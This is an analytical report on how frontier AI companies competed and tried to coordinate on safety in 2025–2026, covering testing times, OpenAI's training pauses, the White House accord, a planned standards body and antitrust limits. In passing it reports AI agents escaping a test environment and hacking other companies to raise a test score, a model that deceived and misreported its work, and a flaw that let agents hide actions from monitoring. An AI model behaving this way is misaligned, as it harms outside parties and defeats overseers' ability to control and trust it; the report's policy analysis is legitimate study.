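The firms also need to agree on a date, because even a perfect inspector would not end the waiting. If B was waiting for A to stop, the inspector would report on Monday that B was still training. The firms could instead both stop on March 1, let inspectors report by March 8, and allow either firm to resume if the other had not stopped. An honest firm would then risk losing about a week if the inspectors caught the other cheating. Cheating would also gain a firm less, so A could start with more than 40% confidence.

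It is also easier to check that a firm has stopped training than that it is careful. To determine whether Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies, an inspector would have to judge whether each competitor could make a strong argument for safety, which would probably require access to staff, internal tests and unreleased models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could help Anthropic judge OpenAI, but Anthropic's promise would still apply only once it had equally strong evidence about every other competitor close to the threshold.

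## How companies behaved under competition in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, OpenAI gave testers much less time than it used to, and several frontier developers released models before publishing safety reports on them. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training and dropped a model it had planned to release. No rival announced a matching pause. The examples of restraint in these two years were therefore brief and mostly came from one company.

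### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. Testers had six months to assess GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and balanced speed and thoroughness well.

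OpenAI had a reasonable case. By then it could improve a model without a major new training run, so releases came more often. OpenAI said its automated tests could keep up with that pace while experts did slower "deep dives". But automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester was describing dangers no one had expected, and a capability jump would probably bring more of them.

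OpenAI revised its safety framework the same month. According to Fortune, it stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the new clause about rivals to commercial pressure to deploy models quickly. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* noted that critics thought OpenAI was already lowering its standards to move faster, and that twelve former employees had recently backed a lawsuit against the company.

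Safety reports are easier to check than testing times, because the dates are public.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No separate report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

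Delays in reporting matter for promises that depend on rivals' safeguards. For six weeks after Grok 4 came out, a competitor that wanted to match xAI's precautions, or to show that they were inadequate, had almost no information about them. However, a late report does not mean that a company skipped the tests, and OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model.

### The US government's intervention in June 2026

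The first major restraint of 2026 came from the government. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the Trump administration's role as gatekeeper to April 7, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

A June executive order created a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis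 that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

This is the clearest case from that year of two leading companies holding models back, and it did not require them to trust each other. It suggests that a government could make the decisions in a shared plan, at least for companies under its control. But the government dealt with each company separately, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework. Companies cannot plan around an unpublished trigger. Withdrawing a model from customers also does not stop its developer from training the next one, so the 19 days without Anthropic's best models may have done little to slow capability gains.

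### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

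OpenAI at first stopped only the work in which frontier models in its research clusters could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

The better-known pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. When OpenAI described the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, its next major model. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the more secure systems.

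OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Given the second reason, OpenAI was partly following its own framework when it paused.

OpenAI reported that the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was checking. The monitoring continues to use extra computing power after training resumes, so a company could fall behind a rival that does not do it. The monitoring is also imperfect because it relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, does not always reveal the model's real motives.

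OpenAI published these details after the two weeks were over. That made it hard for a rival to join, because there were no public terms to accept and no end date to match.

On September 3, 16 days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the company's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI had been able to stop part of its training for two weeks and still release a model it considered the best available. The release does not show that the pause was insincere, since OpenAI had used the time to build safeguards.

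Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### The September pause

OpenAI's second pause began with the September 20 training run described earlier, in which an agent got online. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that after stopping that run, the company decided to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

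OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but the wider halt seems to have started later. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to begin the wider halt a few hours after that disclosure. If so, the wider halt lasted about six days.

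This was the closest any company came in 2026 to carrying out the kind of plan described in the first section. The failure of an assumption in the safety case triggered a specific action, with a condition for ending it. But OpenAI made every decision itself, including whether it had met that condition.

To find out, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had discovered a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified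 the fixes. A rival deciding whether to copy the pause, or to trust that it had achieved anything, would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's word.

Despite the pause, OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the September 20 incident, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The US government did not encourage other companies to join the pause. President Trump said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

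### The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This time internal testing prompted the decision, and there was no known harm to outsiders. Researchers at the company raised concerns, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

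OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was more deceptive than its immediate predecessor and not always honest about what it had or had not done. It was also more likely than that predecessor to act without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

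OpenAI deserves credit for stopping a release before anyone outside the company was hurt, which Zeff calls rare for a major developer. But OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons even if it had ignored the risk of catastrophe, which weakens this case as evidence that a company would sacrifice its position for safety. Customers already had a strong, recent model in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for less than four weeks. A model that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product.

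OpenAI dropped the release without slowing capability gains. It said it would focus on making later models safer and expected them to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Whether any rival slowed in step

The dates do not suggest that other companies slowed their releases when OpenAI paused.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Discloses its two-week training pause | |
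| September 3 | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | |
| September 20 to October 1 | Pauses training of its most capable models; releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | |
| September 28 | Drops GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| October 12 | | Meta introduces Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models |
| November 9 | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | |

Meta launched its model 11 days after OpenAI resumed training. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 six weeks after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. By November 17, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, so if OpenAI's restraint had set it back, it soon mostly caught up.

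Release dates can rule out a general halt in releases, but not a less visible slowdown. A model released in October may have finished most of its training in the summer, so a rival could have slowed its research in September without leaving a visible gap between products. A rival could also have delayed a launch by a few weeks without telling anyone.

Anthropic did take two smaller steps. On October 9 it reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also postponed the start of its next frontier training run by six weeks. The first step followed Anthropic's review of its own incidents, and neither was a public response to OpenAI's pauses. Other companies also had problems to fix. In August, TechSpot described OpenAI as one of several firms whose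 agents had hacked other organizations.

### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company that behaves responsibly can push its competitors to do the same, which he calls a race to the top. If he is right, companies might converge on good practice without a formal agreement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how hiring can push other companies toward responsible practices. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and when they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and other developers can adopt published safety methods directly.

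The best evidence for this is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about a year, and Meta and xAI had theirs by August 2025. The use of embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with continuing, employee-like access, may be spreading in the same way. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI announced embedded assessments in November.

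In both cases, though, governments were asking for the same thing. Britain called for safety frameworks in 2023, and a White House accord encouraged steps like embedded evaluation across the industry. OpenAI had also let METR and Redwood conduct their pilot review earlier in 2026, so it may not have needed Anthropic's example. Amodei has seen the hiring effect firsthand, but he does not name the practices or companies involved, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals.

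The good practices that did not spread were mostly the expensive ones. No competitor copied OpenAI's training pauses. Promises to stop have, if anything, become weaker. Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026, and two months later Meta weakened its own promise to stop. The timing does not prove that Meta was following Anthropic, but a race to the top should have made such promises stronger.

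The way hiring pressure works might explain the difference. Candidates can easily compare published policies when choosing an employer, and a company gives up relatively little by publishing one. It gives up much more by pausing, and candidates may not be able to tell a serious pause from an ordinary delay. Companies would then compete mainly on the kinds of safety that outsiders can see.

Employees can also pressure a company by leaving. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as its race with OpenAI, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If the people who care most about safety stop seeing a clear difference between the companies, Anthropic will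 lose some of its advantage in hiring them and some of its influence on rivals.

Amodei acknowledges that competition can also drive a race to the bottom, and that his strategy has a built-in conflict. A company has more influence when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can confirm some of those choices but can't easily tell how far ahead the company would otherwise have been.

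A change in capabilities may sometimes influence a company more than a rival's example does. On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supported four California bills, including one on independent assessment of AI risks. He said OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also said OpenAI supported independent audits in Massachusetts. That same week, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat audit requirements in Massachusetts. The public endorsement makes it harder for OpenAI to oppose audits later, but its lobbying on the details will be a better test of its support.

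### Pressure from stock-market listings

Plans to sell shares to the public give companies another reason not to slow development. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and the Financial Times reported in December that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for one. OpenAI said at the time that a listing was not its focus, and Anthropic said it had not decided whether or when to list.

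A company about to sell shares has a strong reason not to announce a long pause, because investors would lower their revenue forecasts and might doubt that the company could stay ahead. The pressure is greatest just before the sale, when a delay of a few months could reduce the money the company raises to pay for years of computing power. If two rivals planned to list in the same season, each would be especially reluctant to pause first. A joint pause would hurt their fundraising less, because investors could not simply move their money from one to the other.

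Investors also reward the automation of AI development, which a shared plan is supposed to control. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure suggests high productivity to investors, but it also gives safety reviewers a reason to check whether AI research is becoming automated.

On the other hand, companies that raise money from the public have to be careful about what they leave out of their disclosures to investors. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for automated AI research appeared in a document for investors. Securities law could therefore lead companies to disclose information that a voluntary safety policy would let them keep private, although the law protects investors rather than people harmed by a catastrophe.

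No public evidence shows that a planned stock market listing changed any of the safety decisions described here. OpenAI paused training and dropped a model despite any pressure it felt. A government asked to enforce a long pause would also have to consider the effect on ordinary people's savings, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

### What the pauses can show about cause

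OpenAI's two training pauses fit the idea that companies slow down only after something goes wrong, but GPT-6.1 Astra does not, and even the pauses had several possible causes. OpenAI gave two reasons in August, and TechSpot notes that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The September halt came as the company was warning federal agencies about its agents' behavior. Any of these might have been enough, and there is no way to test what would have happened without one of them.

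The public record is also biased toward certain cases. A company can delay a model for safety reasons without saying so, but it will find it hard to stay silent after breaking into another firm's systems. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters. Companies could therefore be showing restraint before incidents more often than the public examples suggest.

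Employees at several leading companies have claimed in a public petition that no lab can risk slowing down alone. The pauses count against the strongest version of that claim, since OpenAI slowed down alone twice and was still at or near the frontier in November. But the pauses set OpenAI back only slightly. Even if they had stopped all of its progress, which they did not, the stoppage would have totaled about 25 days. On METR's trend, a rival's time horizon would grow by about 17% in that time, but would more than triple over a six-month pause. No frontier developer has stopped for that long while its rivals continued, so the experience of 2026 is little evidence of whether one would.

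## What the companies have agreed with one another

When OpenAI paused training in 2026, no agreement required its rivals to do the same. The companies had by then promised to share some information about dangers, publish safety frameworks and let outsiders audit their controls, and three of them were planning a standards body. They have gone no further partly because rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. California and the European Union have set some common rules, but those rules don't specify what the companies should do together after a capability jump.

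### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds research and publishes guidance on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Its most relevant work for a shared plan is an information-sharing agreement, which all six members had signed by March 2025. It covers exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

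If one member discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets past its own safeguards and probably everyone else's, it can warn the other five so they can fix the problem before the method spreads. No company gives up a lead by doing this. But if a member's model suddenly became much better at AI research, warning the others would give away its most valuable secret and might tempt them to speed up. Members keep what they share confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them would give such a warning.

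The Forum has not announced any requirement that companies act on a warning. Its agreement could help companies notice a capability jump, but each would decide alone how to respond. xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign, so they might not hear about the jump.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai. No other agreement described here includes as wide a range of frontier developers.

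Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

This is the only agreement among the companies with a rule about stopping. The signatories all made the same promise, but they did not promise to act together. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and one company's decision to stop does not oblige the others to do anything.

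By METR's count, twelve companies had published the promised policies by March 2025, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and finished it in August. Mistral still had not published a policy when the Future of Life Institute graded the company in 2026.

Anthropic and Meta both loosened their own stopping rules in 2026, which weakened the promise to stop. Neither change is clearly a breach, because a company that sets its own thresholds can also revise them. The signatories appointed nobody to decide what counts as a breach and set no penalty for one. A company deciding whether to pause could therefore learn little from a rival's signature.

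### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a new agreement at the White House. The companies' signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the agreement's name is Trump's preferred term for AI, although the name suggests a plan for AI far beyond human ability.

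The signatories begin by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Most of the rest is promises that each company makes about itself, in four layers.

The first layer is to "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). These controls apply during training and deployment and cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into systems. Each company must "empower an internal team" to confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside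 auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these parties and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designed its monitoring to examine one in every hundred sessions, an auditor could confirm that it did so, but the accord does not require the auditor to ask whether that is enough.

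The accord also has no provision that a capability jump would trigger. A company must fix problems that its controls or auditors identify, but a model that suddenly became far more capable might not count as a problem if every control worked as designed. The company would then have no duty under the accord to stop training, tell its rivals or wait for their response. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals would not see the auditor's findings.

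The signatories' only joint duty is to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They could use these meetings to write a shared plan, but they have not promised to.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the closest thing to a penalty may be action by the US Federal Trade Commission, which can use consumer law against companies that mislead customers about their practices, though this would be a slow and uncertain way to enforce a safety promise.

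Much of this had been promised before. In July 2023, the Biden administration announced the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in which seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to outside security testing before release and to sharing information about risks with one another. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the signatories of the 2026 accord already followed several of its practices, and that existing controls had not prevented OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

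The accord could still do some good inside a company. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team with direct access to independent directors would be harder to ignore. xAI and Meta also had more to change, because they had done less than Anthropic or OpenAI to open themselves to outside review.

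Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also said the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

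Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and perhaps a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The text the companies signed gives no outside body the power to inspect them or settle a dispute. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government's framework for early access to new models, which the companies discussed at the White House in August, is just as opaque.

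### The planned standards body

Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are working on a more ambitious project, an AI safety standards body. They were already discussing it before Amodei called publicly for coordination in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 11, Sam Altman hinted in an interview at a coming pact among the leading companies (Oreskovic, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on the standards body but did not announce a joint slowdown.

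The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, gives the most detailed account of the plan. The organization would tentatively be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also decide which models need assessment and spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made. For example, it could give the accord's auditors a common definition of an adequate control,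 which the accord lacks.

As of late September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA would run its own tests or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that already tests some models. SAFA's possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

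According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 but had not set out its enforcement powers. The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law. FINRA can fine them or expel them from the industry, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA would have no such backing, so a company that disliked one of its rulings could leave and keep selling its models.

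Google, Anthropic and OpenAI originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a joint public-private body, but it stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed the idea. The administration then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, 李 writes. The working group did not expect to cover Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, but might add them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out makes agreement easier, but they could catch up while the members slow down. Some people in the industry also worry that the largest companies would write rules that keep smaller competitors out.

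This table compares the agreements with the six parts of a shared plan.

| Agreement | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Outside check | Penalty | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's information sharing, 2025 | A member learns of a flaw, threat or dangerous capability | The member | Warn other members | None announced | None announced | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A risk exceeds the company's own threshold | Each company | Do not develop or deploy | No binding inspection | None | When safeguards bring the risk below the threshold |
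| White House accord, 2026 | None for a capability jump | Each company, overseen by its board | Fix problems with controls | Auditor reports to the board | None | None |
| SAFA, as planned in September 2026 | SAFA would decide which models need assessment | Not settled | Test models and report incidents | Accredited auditors | Not settled | Not settled |

### Competition law

SAFA could eventually supply a trigger and an independent decision-maker. Companies would find it harder to agree on what to do once the trigger is met, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may decide together. In the United States, courts rule some agreements between competitors illegal without considering their justification, such as those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by weighing harm to competition against benefits. Customers who win a case can recover three times their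 losses.

Companies can usually publish safety research together, warn each other about security flaws and develop common tests. Chris Lehane of OpenAI compares this to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Voluntary standards are also common, but they become suspect when companies use them to shut out a rival. In 1988 the US Supreme Court let a case go ahead against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. A small AI company excluded by SAFA's rules might make a similar complaint.

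An agreement to slow down carries more risk. If three companies agreed in December not to release a more capable model until June, customers would lose six months of competition for better products. A court could see that as a restriction on output. A joint limit on the size of training runs would raise the same question, even if each company still chose its own release dates. The companies would also need to be careful about what they told one another while negotiating, since competitors can use information such as launch dates and prices for unreleased models to collude.

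Safety is not an automatic defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. Defenders of a joint AI pause would be making a similar argument, though they could add that the pause was short, that it applied only to a specific danger, and that customers benefit from products they can trust. No court has ruled on such a case, so it is uncertain how much these points would help.

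Regulators have pursued car companies over agreements to slow the development of a technology. The US Justice Department sued the major American carmakers in 1969 for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. European law specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development", although it allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits outweigh their harm to competition. Unlike the carmakers, who were holding back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be slowing down in order to protect it. But in both car cases, regulators treated the pace of development as something companies are supposed to compete on.

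A company can lawfully slow down alone, even because it expects its rivals to follow, provided they have not agreed on it. The conditional commitments described earlier carry more legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only major rival the terms on which Valassis would end a price war. An AI company that announces it will pause if its rivals do has a better reason than Valassis had, but it would still be wise to have a lawyer read the announcement first.

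### Whether safety has to wait for an exemption

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. Amodei was more cautious, writing that some kinds of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted by Oreskovic).

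Altman and Amodei can both be right. Altman's view fits the work OpenAI was already doing with its rivals, most of which is legal or could be made so with ordinary precautions. Amodei was talking about limiting the rate of progress, which is much closer to a restriction on output. Antitrust law therefore gives companies little reason not to share safety research or agree on tests, but it is a real obstacle to the joint slowdown that a shared plan might require.

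Companies have a few ways to reduce the antitrust risk. They can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge an agreement, but its answer would not prevent customers from suing. The president's approval, including Trump's signature on the White House accord, would not protect a later agreement to slow down. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise prices by showing that government officials had known about it and gone along with it. Congress has reduced the damages that registered research ventures and standards bodies can face, but the protection for standards bodies does not cover the companies that take part in them.

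Only a law could give the companies firm protection for a pause. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson reported in September that the exemption was said to be part of a defense bill. It would make some warnings safer to send, but it would not let companies agree on what to do next, such as stopping their largest training runs.

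### What the law already requires in an emergency

Governments can avoid this difficulty by imposing the same rules on every company, because obeying a law is not an agreement with rivals. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must follow their published frameworks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

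Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of model weights or a loss of control if either causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke this and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

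A capability jump might not fit any of these categories. If a new model made a company's research five times faster without hurting or deceiving anyone, the company would not have to file an incident report. The jump might appear in its next summary of internal risks, normally due every three months. The law does not require the state to warn other developers or give it the power to halt training. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, but copying SB 53 nationally would leave the same gaps.

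The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

Under that chapter, a company should go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. These are risks large enough to affect society as a whole, and the code requires every signatory to consider loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This provision is closer to a common stopping rule than anything in the White House accord. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories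 could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

The code also sets shorter deadlines for some emergencies. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. As in California, a sudden gain in ability does not by itself count as an incident.

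The penalties are much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which the company's rivals could not do. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on that market, so a developer that kept its most capable model in an American data center to help build the next one could remain largely outside the Commission's authority.

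## Proposals for slowing down together

Between June and November 2026, leaders at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposed ways for frontier developers to coordinate, several of which would slow AI development. Under the most concrete proposal, no company would train a model past an agreed score until people had shown that they could still monitor such models. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had published data that could support such a limit, but the companies had not agreed on a score, an inspector or a penalty.

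### The proposals from June to November

In June, Anthropic called for "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development while society caught up. Scientific American reported that the proposal was loosely modeled on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic thought a pause would hold only if all the leading companies took part and could prove it, but gave few other details.

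Two proposals followed in July. Hassabis suggested the standards body that three companies are now planning, though its organizers have not said whether it could limit the pace of development. Employees of several frontier developers also signed a public statement claiming that no company could risk slowing down alone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134, and other counts exceed 1,200. The employees could not commit their employers to anything, but their statement made it harder for executives to say that only outsiders wanted to slow down.

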